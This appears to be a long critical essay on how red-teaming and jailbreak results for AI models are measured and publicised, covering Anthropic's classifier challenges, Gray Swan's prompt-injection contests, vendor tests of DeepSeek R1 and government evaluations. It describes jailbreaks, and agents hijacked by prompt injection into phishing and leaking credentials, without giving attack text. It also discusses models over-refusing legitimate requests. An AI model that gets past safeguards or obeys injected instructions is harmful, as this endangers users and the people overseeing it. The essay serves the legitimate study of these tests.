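Replaying old prompts is a fairly easy test. Even the model without safety training gave a forbidden answer to only about 16% of them, and the team acknowledged that nobody had aimed an attack at the improved filters. The 0.38-point increase in refusals amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic noted that the difference was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, where a legitimate user is most likely to run into the filter.

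The prototype's refusal rate also makes the count of 183 active participants less impressive. Anthropic counted anyone who had sent at least 15 messages and been blocked at least three times. If the 44% rate applied to single messages, someone who sent 15 harmless ones would have been blocked about six or seven times. The estimated hours are a better measure of participants' effort.

All of these details are in the paper, and its abstract distinguishes an "early" system from "enhanced" classifiers. But the title mentions only the thousands of hours, and the abstract ends by describing a defence that is both robust and practical as "tractable". A hurried reader could easily conclude that people had spent 3,000 hours attacking a filter that used little compute and rarely refused honest users, though nobody had yet done so. *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, an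 item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, combined the two results in this way. It began with the thousands of hours of human attempts, went on to "minimal increases in refusal rates and compute costs", and left out the prototype's 44%.

### A week open to the public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It left the filters unchanged throughout, so participants could build on what they had learned.

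Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed them on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including prizes for two who had not qualified under the original terms.

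Anthropic added these results to the page where it had announced the safeguard, and later added the winners' names. It was also restrained in its choice of figures. It reported 339 participants, with more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort, counting only people who had passed at least one question. It put the total number who had tried, 13,960, in a footnote, although four winners out of 13,960 would have made the filters look much more effective than four out of 339.

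The universal jailbreak doesn't contradict the first exercise, even if one ignores the change of version. With no success among 183 people, the 3/*n* bound allows a success rate of up to about 1.6% per participant, and one success among 339 people is well below that, at about 0.3%. But many more than 339 capable people will test a safeguard that is exposed to the whole internet.

Anthropic did not give the refusal rate of the version it opened to the public. Judging by the challenge's subject, it seems to have been close to the improved chemical-weapons version. In a 2026 post about a newer system, Anthropic presented the single universal jailbreak, the 4.4%, the 0.38% and the 23.7% as results for one "first generation" of classifiers. Grouping them may be accurate if the public challenge used the improved version, but the post doesn't mention the prototype that people attacked for two months,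 or its refusal rate.

### What a prize can and cannot show

A prize attracts people who find it worth the work, including hobbyists, students and professional testers, but probably not a criminal group with a better use for a working jailbreak. Anthropic also selected its first group partly for ethical judgement, which the attackers it worries about would lack. It paid once an answer reached half the detail of the unprotected model's answer. Sharma and colleagues conceded that participants might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives.

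The choice of questions also affects the result. In the first exercise, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. An organiser could choose ten questions like the hardest one to get a clean result, or ten like the easiest to get a dramatic failure. Sharma and colleagues recommended choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered. They also tested only a chatbot with preset questions, so their result is weak evidence about other products that use the same model.

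Anthropic set a demanding standard for a win, requiring one jailbreak to work on every question, though someone who lacks only one step of a process doesn't need a universal jailbreak. But the grading made some partial successes look more serious than they were. Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grading scheme, and that the answers were often less useful than their scores implied. The grader also had problems in the public challenge, where it refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic calculated that a corrected run would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It then regraded the attempts of two people who had stopped one level short of the end.

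Participants had some advantages over real attackers. The grader told them whether an answer was good enough, which a weapon-maker could learn only by trying to follow it. Outside a contest, Anthropic could also investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the filters, and fix weaknesses it learned about. No one can calculate how far these advantages offset the participants' limits on time and money, so a contest's success rate is a poor forecast of the rate in real use, and its list of successful attacks is a more dependable result.

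### What later tests found

Anthropic used that list. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported further paid attacks on the original two-filter design and on three successors. A weakness counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and the jailbreaks counted as universal here got answers to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the paid programme |
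|---|---|---|---|
| Original two filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version, cheaper to run | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the original design reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. The first exercise had produced no universal jailbreak of this design, but now people could find one with a few days' work. The filters and the model behind them had changed in the meantime, however.

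According to a footnote about the two-stage version, participants in the paid programme made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A sponsor that had ended its testing with the contest could truthfully have advertised that no universal jailbreak had been found.

The newest version has a similar record, and Anthropic wrote that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" in a post that left out the footnote about the previous version. The results are encouraging but weaker than they look, because this version faced fewer attempts than any of the others. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks. If successes arrive at random, a system no better than the original would show no universal jailbreaks about 32% of the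 time, and at most one high-risk weakness about 12% of the time. The comparison is even less certain because real attacks come in clusters, as one person's discovery leads to the next.

The drop in refusals that the post reports depends on the baseline. Anthropic announced that the new system refuses only 0.05% of harmless queries, "an 87% drop" from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for the two-filter design they tested, and the drop from that figure is about 32%. Both intermediate designs refused slightly less often than the final one. The larger saving is in computing costs, to which the new system adds only about 1%.

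Outside organisations also attacked various versions, including two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, and the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Cunningham and colleagues thanked all three, but their main text doesn't report what each found. In July 2026 FAR.AI launched a public ranking of developers' safeguards, which it called independent. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), put the difference between frontier models in the headline.

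Anthropic's experience is typical of the field. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to published defences defeated most of those previously reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

### From contests to launch charts

Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, attacked some of Anthropic's early prototypes and has built a business around contests. Since September 2024 it has run the Arena, a website where people compete for money by breaking AI models. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*) that in the first contest, people often broke models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. He said models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but somebody could usually break them within about a day.

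The newer contests mostly test agents, AI systems that browse, write code or send messages for a user. They focus mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent reads during a task. Businesses care about this when deciding whether to give an agent access to their email, so developers now compare their models' resistance to prompt injection at product launches.

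In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest with strong safeguards against a sponsor's influence. It hid the names of the 22 models from participants, and Gray Swan (2025) announced that UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, judged submissions. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 of them successful, and $171,800 in prizes. The rules also set aside $10,000 for people who found models refusing legitimate requests, a prize that would have immediately exposed this fault in Anthropic's prototype.

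The success rate still depends on how one counts. The summary of *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about these contests by Zou (2025), gives both a "100%" attack success rate and one violation in every 25 chats. Both can be true if the first figure counts an agent as broken once any attack works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest on prompt injection, in which 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. That is 3.2% of the chats, or 12.8% of the attacks that participants chose to submit. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported that "no model came out clean".

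Developers quote these results widely. By May 2026, system cards for 11 recent models had cited Gray Swan, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). Gray Swan encourages the practice on its sales pages. *Test Safety at Scale* offers contest findings as "intelligence you can cite in system cards, safety reports, and regulatory submissions", and *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* is addressed to developers whose safety claims "need to survive public scrutiny". Neither page promises a favourable result, but both present the published citation as part of what the customer is buying.

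An accurate chart in launch material can still be of little use to a buyer. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests. Once several models score close to perfect on a test, their order on the chart no longer means much, and a buyer learns more from how they perform against attackers who adapt.

### Who pays, who sees the data and which models compete

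In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection attacks. Kahn reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, sponsored the prizes. All four make the kind of models that Gray Swan ranks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with its new model the following month, charts Gray Swan results and states a few lines later that Reflection is co-sponsoring the contest, so readers can take the relationship into account. Evolv made no comparable disclosure about its own test.

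Sponsorship by several rivals is also less worrying than sponsorship by one, because a result that unfairly favored Anthropic would annoy Google. But the sponsors share an interest in a contest that the public trusts and that none of them fails badly, and Gray Swan depends on developers as customers. These are reasons for caution about what Gray Swan chooses to test, but nothing in the published results suggests that it has altered a score.

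Much of the data stays with Gray Swan and its customers. Link explained that the company uses attacks from the Arena to train two products, one that tests models and one that blocks attacks on them. It therefore gains from every successful attack on a model it didn't make. It offers developers "full access to results" in comparisons with their peers. It also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, whose participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders learn what happened there only if Gray Swan or the developer publishes it. NIST, through CAISI, provided a partial check on the earlier contest with 13 models by analysing the data with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several developers.

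Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website, is partly open. The company promises to test each new release and publish every result, which would prevent a developer from suppressing a bad one. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. The headline figures are the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% in November 2026. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

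Participants in the Arena's contest of late November 2026 made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If participants spread their attempts evenly across the models, even GPT-6.1 Terra failed more than 600 times.

Gray Swan advertises a network of more than 23,000 red-teamers "and growing", but only 4,508 people took part in that contest, and only 1,179 of them broke anything. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack the best models as the work has become more technical. A falling success rate could therefore mean that models have improved, or that fewer skilled people are attacking them.

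The versions tested may also differ from the ones customers use. The public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show how much the safeguards contribute. In the contest with 13 models, the organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of them, to be fair to models that lack it, but left it on for three, including one of Anthropic's. Customers who use the other models with reasoning on can't judge from that ranking how well those models resist attacks.

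On 2 December 2026, Gray Swan added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The name suggests that this is Gray Swan's own hardened edition of Nemotron, the model that came last in its November contest. If so, the company is scoring its own work on a private test that it wrote.

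## Security firms and rivals test other companies' systems: from DeepSeek R1 to Anthropic

A company that sells protection for AI systems gains when its attacks on another company's model succeed, because it can cite each success as an argument for buying its filters, monitoring or further testing. Evolv and Anthropic, by contrast, each hoped that attacks on their own product would fail. A security vendor seldom needs permission to test a model. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot, and some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The vendor chooses the target, the attacks and the publication date, and the developer does not get to edit the report before it is published.

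### Fifty prompts against DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. It rivalled OpenAI's best model on several tests, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. On 31 January, while R1 was still prominent in the news, Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published the results of an attack on it. The researchers worked at the University of Pennsylvania and at Robust Intelligence, a security company Cisco had acquired. Their method resembled the one in AI Defense, a Cisco product.

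Cisco tested R1 with 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, an algorithm searched for a jailbreak. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which it found one, was 100% for R1. Cisco wrote that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt", in stark contrast to other leading models, which had shown "at least partial resistance".

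| Model | Developer | Requests that succeeded, out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

Cisco published the other models' results in a chart, and news outlets each reported only some of them. Futurism gave the figures for Llama and o1-preview, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave Claude's. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed the 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro". No such model exists, and the name looks like a blend of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both of which are on ITPro's list of the models tested.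 Readers' comments under Cisco's post show that the figure is GPT-4o's. Gemini's rate was between 36% and 96%, the range SecurityWeek gave for the models between o1 and R1.

Llama's "partial resistance" therefore came to two refusals in 50 requests. If R1 and Llama were equally weak and two refusals fell at random among their 100 results, the probability that both fell on Llama would be 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25%. The probability that both fell on the same model would be about 49%. Two equally weak models would show a gap this large in about half of such tests, so the result doesn't show that Llama is more resistant than R1.

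The gap between R1 and GPT-4o is harder to attribute to chance. If the two models were equally vulnerable, all seven refusals would come from GPT-4o only about 0.6% of the time, so R1 probably was weaker against these attacks. But when the models with published figures are ranked, the widest gap between neighbors is between two American models, GPT-4o at 86% and Claude at 36%, not between a Chinese model and an American one.

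The 100% success rate also does not establish that the algorithm would succeed on all 400 of HarmBench's requests. If it would have failed on 20 of them, a random draw of 50 would still have missed all 20 about 6% of the time. Cisco's post omits the number of attempts the algorithm made at each request. With enough attempts, the success rate for every weak model approaches 100%, which hides the differences among them.

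The scoring has a similar limit. Cisco used software to detect refusals and people to verify the jailbreaks, but reported the result as the share of requests that got an "affirmative answer". One reader asked under the post whether R1's forbidden answers were correct, which can't be determined from the post. The researchers also set each model's randomness to zero so that others could reproduce the results. That was reasonable for a comparison, but a real attacker can raise the randomness and ask again, so the 26% for o1-preview is closer to a minimum than an estimate of its vulnerability.

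Little of this reached the headlines. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had failed every test, but it wrongly described the 50 prompts as common jailbreaks. The prompts were harmful requests, and the algorithm had to find the jailbreaks. An early commenter on Cisco's page pointed out that "Llama and GPT 4o don't fare much better". "Three leading models fail on more than 85% of harmful requests" would have been an equally accurate headline and more useful to a company choosing a model. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B six months earlier, but R1 was in the news in January 2025, and Cisco gave that attention as its reason for the test.

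Cisco went further than its data when it suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including the ones that taught R1 to reason, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". But the only other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, was the hardest to break, and Llama, which is not a reasoning model, did about as badly as R1. To test the idea, Cisco would have had to attack the same model before and after that training. A commenter's simpler explanation was that DeepSeek had put little effort into safeguards.

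Cisco also wrote that the research "reaffirms the importance" of third-party guardrails, a type of filter that Cisco sells. The researchers reported no test of R1 with such a filter in place. The advice may be good, since a company that deploys an open-weight model has to supply its own protection, but the results from the 50 prompts provide no evidence about how well such filters work.

### Enkrypt AI's ratios

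On the same day as Cisco, Enkrypt AI (2025), which calls itself the world's leading AI security and compliance platform, announced that R1 was "11x more likely to generate harmful content" than OpenAI's o1. Its press release began by mentioning the trillion dollars that R1 had reportedly wiped off stock markets.

A buyer can learn very little from a ratio without the rates behind it. Eleven times as likely could mean 55% against 5%, or 0.11% against 0.01%. In the first case the buyer should worry about one model, and in the second about neither. When the smaller rate is close to zero, a few failures more or less can also change the ratio a lot. Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) puts R1's rate for harmful content at 45%, so o1's must have been about 4%. The text of the report doesn't give the number of prompts. If there had been 100 per model, o1 would have failed on about four. Two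 more failures by o1 would have lowered the headline ratio to 7.5, and two fewer would have raised it to more than 22.

Dividing R1's rates by the ratios in the report gives approximate rates for the other models:

| Test | R1 (reported) | o1 (implied) | Claude 3 Opus (implied) | GPT-4o (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Insecure code | 78% | 17% | 31% | 62% |
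| "CBRN" | 13% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Toxic language | 7% | 3% | Almost none | 1.5% |
| Bias | 83% | Similar to R1 | 28% | Similar to R1 |

R1 looks bad in this table too, doing worse than all three rivals in four of the five tests. But the summary on the page for Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* makes the results look far more lopsided. It lists four ratios, each comparing R1 with the rival that has the largest ratio stated in the full report: o1 for harmful content and insecure code, GPT-4o for toxicity and Claude 3 Opus for bias. A customer reading "3x more biased than claude-3-opus" would not guess that two OpenAI models were about as biased as R1. GPT-4o also did poorly on insecure code, with an implied 62%, but the summary omits the report's finding that R1 was "1.25 times more vulnerable" than GPT-4o.

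Enkrypt AI's "CBRN" label also overstates what the company tested. CBRN normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Enkrypt AI says its test consisted of queries about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* turned a ratio against one model in one category into a general claim about danger and chatbots. Enkrypt AI's figure against GPT-4o was 2.5. Cisco's numbers give a ratio of about 3.8 for nearly the same pair of models, with DeepSeek R1 at 100% and o1-preview at 26%. Because o1-preview scored 26%, no model could have scored more than about 3.8 times as badly on Cisco's test. A ratio therefore depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the models.

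Enkrypt AI ended its report with a checklist of remedies that included guardrails, continuous automated red-teaming and monitoring. On the last page, the company said its own platform automatically detects, removes and monitors threats.

### A larger test, with the names left out

Vendors' tests have since become bigger and more careful. In September 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers, sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts about cyberattacks. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reported that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model (one that its developer keeps on its own servers) stayed under 16%, and the best two under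 1%.

Sampling error is no longer the main worry. If the 1,849 prompts were independent, a rate of 44% would have a margin of about two percentage points either way, compared with about 14 points for a test with 50 prompts. The true margin is somewhat wider because prompts that share a tactic or subject tend to succeed or fail together. The rule for a violation is also stricter than one that counts any affirmative answer, since the response had to be "offensive in orientation" and specific enough to act on. Another AI model judged the responses.

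Scale's commercial position differs from Cisco's. Oathout and colleagues write that Scale does this work for "frontier labs, enterprises, and public sector clients", so the closed models that did well come from the part of the industry that buys its services. Meta, itself a developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. These ties give Scale a reason to make red-teaming look necessary and its customers look competent, as the published result does. The result could still be right. A large gap between open-weight and closed models is plausible because a closed model's developer can put filters around it, while an open-weight model often comes without any.

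The post explains its method in detail, including how graders judge a request separately from the response and why a model that refuses legitimate security work has also failed. The results are harder to check. The paragraph that reports them identifies models only as open-weight or closed, so buyers can't tell which to avoid, and developers such as DeepSeek or Meta can't contest their scores. The paragraph also doesn't give an error rate for the AI judge. As in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that errs differently on different models can create or widen a gap between their scores. Only very unusual errors could turn 1% into 44%, but the order of the models in between could easily be wrong.

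Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model "the way attackers use it", as a coding agent that writes and runs programs. They also warn that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, so their graders score whole conversations. The published percentages come from single prompts, so they can't measure either danger.

They use the 44% to argue against excessive caution. They reason that if an open-weight model will answer anyway, a closed model that refuses to explain a common security tool inconveniences defenders and stops nobody. That is sensible for basic questions, but the 44% doesn't establish it for dangerous ones. The open-weight model produced no violation on 56% of the prompts, and the test didn't measure whether its answers were as good as a stronger model's.

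### Cathedral and Anthropic's office software

Attacking a company's internal computers without permission is usually a crime, unlike prompting its chatbot. Anthropic gives limited permission through a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting security faults. In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's business systems under that programme. The agents got in through administration and sales software made by other companies, and Cathedral did not test any AI model. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, specified that the agents did not get in through Claude, but many readers will have seen only a headline such as *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

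Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The company builds offensive and defensive cyber tools for the US military, according to *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* (Constantin, 2026). A successful intrusion at one of the best-known AI companies is excellent advertising for such a firm.

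The *Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and first reported the story on 26 October. Cathedral wrote that its agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and internal messages about advanced models. It called the result "a wake-up call for every company in America".

Anthropic confirmed much of this. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged the researchers had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. These systems held business contacts at customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that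 it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the same weaknesses.

Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the intrusion's implications for national security, and accused it of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. Chowdhary noted that nobody had independently confirmed either account.

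The 12-hour figure also depends on when the count begins. According to Anthropic, the researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into the company's own software, then turned to the third-party tools. If so, "under 12 hours" leaves out the time spent on routes that failed, much as a published attack success rate can leave out earlier failed tests. The figure is still relevant to Anthropic's defenders, because an attacker needs only one route that works, but it understates how hard the company is to break into.

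Outside opinion came mainly from one named expert, Alex Stamos, who read the draft at the *Post*'s invitation. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *Post*'s story, gives his view. Stamos is chief information security officer at Cognition, which, like Anthropic, makes AI coding tools. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said connections to outside applications are a risk for companies everywhere and hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

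An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration was more alarmed, and told the *Post* that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. The official had reason to be biased. The official said three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for cybersecurity work. The administration had also been in conflict with Anthropic since earlier in the year, when the company refused to let the government use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Gavin Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly played a part in that dispute.

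According to 凤凰网, people familiar with the matter told the *Post* that Cathedral targeted Anthropic to highlight the security problems of leading American AI developers. That purpose is compatible with discovery testing, and Cathedral behaved partly like a discovery tester. It reported the faults to Anthropic and the software vendors, and did not publicly name the vendors. Anthropic closed the routes and switched the affected software back on only after confirming that the vendors had repaired it.

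### Meta's teenage test accounts

Rivals also test each other's systems without announcing it. Ticong (June 2026) wrote in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* that Meta's contractors had reportedly used accounts posing as teenagers to put high-risk prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. The threat model is unusual because the simulated user is someone the chatbot might harm, not someone trying to misuse it. An outsider has to pose as a young user to see how a rival's product would respond to one.

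The reported facts don't establish why Meta wanted the answers. It makes chatbots that teenagers use, so it could have wanted a benchmark for its own safeguards, or examples to train them on. It could equally have wanted to argue to regulators that its competitors were no better. The transcripts would suit any of these purposes, so better evidence would be what Meta did next, especially whether it told OpenAI, Google and Character.AI about any dangerous answers its contractors received. If Meta kept those answers to itself, teenagers using the other products got no benefit from the testing, even if Meta learned from it.

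### The case for letting interested parties test

Vendors and rivals may find and publish weaknesses that a developer would prefer not to look for or disclose. A developer's own system card will rarely rank its model last. Competitors can also challenge a developer's boasts, as well as its safeguards. In 2026 the security firm AISLE disputed what Anthropic had said about a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Cisco spent less than $50 on its test of R1, and the model can be downloaded, so anyone who doubts a vendor's finding can try a similar attack on it. Repeating Cisco's exact test would also require the algorithm Cisco used.

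Other testers also found DeepSeek's models weak. Adversa AI, another security company, reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek's model was very easy to jailbreak. Its agreement with Cisco is weaker evidence than it might be, because both firms profit from finding that models are unsafe. FAR.AI, as a nonprofit, has less to gain. *Security Stress Test* describes its attacks on a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attackers with little skill got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. The US government has also tested DeepSeek's models, and its rivalry with China gives it an interest in the results.

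Cisco was therefore very probably right in its main finding that R1's safeguards were easy to bypass, even though its headline singled out one of several weak models. Publicity did less to get such faults fixed. FAR.AI found that an already public jailbreak written for V4-Pro's predecessor worked on V4-Pro without any changes.

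## Governments test chatbots: DeepSeek, an unpublished report and covert tests

Officials who test chatbots may want a particular result, even though they usually aren't selling a filter or defending a product. Their government may want to promote an industry, argue for a law or avoid annoying a new president. Government bodies also decide whether to publish their testers' findings.

### DeepSeek against American models

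On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1). CAISI compared them on 19 benchmarks with three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Opus 4. In its announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST said DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

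In one security test, agents built on R1-0528 abandoned their user's task to follow an attacker's instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. NIST's announcement, like Enkrypt AI's summary, included only the ratio. The American rate can't have been higher than about 8%, because the R1-0528 rate can't exceed 100%.

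The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because the announcement gives both rates. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A model trained to resist that technique would do better against it than against a new one, so the 8% is probably closer to a minimum than to the rate a skilled attacker would achieve.

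Near the top, the announcement quotes Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees NIST. He said the evaluation clearly showed that "American AI dominates", and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He promised that his department would ensure continued American leadership in AI.

### The case against the evaluation, and for it

The government had chosen to publicise the faults of Chinese models before anyone ran a test. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, and NIST describes CAISI as the American industry's main point of contact in the government and a key element in advancing American leadership. This prior choice is a more useful objection to the evaluation than some critics' charge that it was xenophobic.

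Rozen and Godoy of Reuters reported in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the Trump administration had expanded a programme in which government scientists examine American developers' unreleased models for risks. Developers can fix faults found this way before release, whereas DeepSeek's faults were made public in a press release that included a minister's comment.

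The choice of reference models also limits the conclusions. CAISI compared one Chinese developer with two American ones, but NIST's summary is about "U.S. models". CAISI tested nothing from Google, xAI or Meta, whose Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. It also didn't test a model from a third country, which would have helped to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being made by DeepSeek. The most informative comparison would have been with gpt-oss, which is open-weight like DeepSeek's models, but the announcement combines the American results into one figure.

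The claim about cost is weaker still. NIST announced that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the evidence it gave compared only two models. One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

The security measurements still seem sound. For both headline figures, CAISI used R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. A tester who wanted the widest gap would have picked one of the others. The gap is also too large to attribute to judge error. If the two sides had been equally weak, the judge's error rates on them would have had to add up to at least 86% to produce figures of 94% and 8%.

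Cisco and FAR.AI, whose interests differ from the government's, also found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to bypass. Anyone who doubts the results can download the model and try their own attacks. The worry that political appointees are trying to steer NIST is reasonable, but it is not proof that any of these numbers is wrong.

CAISI was very probably right that R1-0528 was much easier to misuse than the American models it chose for comparison, but Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI doesn't follow from that. A company deciding whether to use DeepSeek can act on CAISI's finding and ignore his conclusion.

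### A later evaluation

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, this time on five areas of ability, with resistance to jailbreaks not among them. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model to date in those areas. These are four of the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
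| PortBench (software, built by CAISI) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |

DeepSeek's model beat Anthropic's on two of these tests, and NIST published those results without apparent difficulty. A reader looking for bias might instead point to PortBench, where DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points, compared with seven on the public software test. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, as Gray Swan does with its test questions, so outsiders can't check the result.

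However, the four models rank in the same order on both software tests, and PortBench also widens the gap between GPT-5.5 and the other two American models. One would expect both results from a harder test, but not from one designed to embarrass DeepSeek. The choice of reference model matters more. On PortBench, V4 Pro is far behind GPT-5.5 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, so a government could truthfully announce either result.

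### The report that never came out

A year before the first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST took part in a test whose results might have embarrassed American companies. The test was part of a pilot programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In the autumn of 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an online qualifying round, open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three applications designed to be harmless. One was meant to discuss television without revealing spoilers, which stood in for private or dangerous information.

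The organisers then drew a team from the 30 highest scorers for an event held alongside CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, that October. The targets were now real products, submitted by four companies that had applied to take part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* explains that the red-teamers had to find weaknesses in the products and judge whether AI 600-1, NIST's catalogue of generative AI risks, was useful as a guide for red-teaming.

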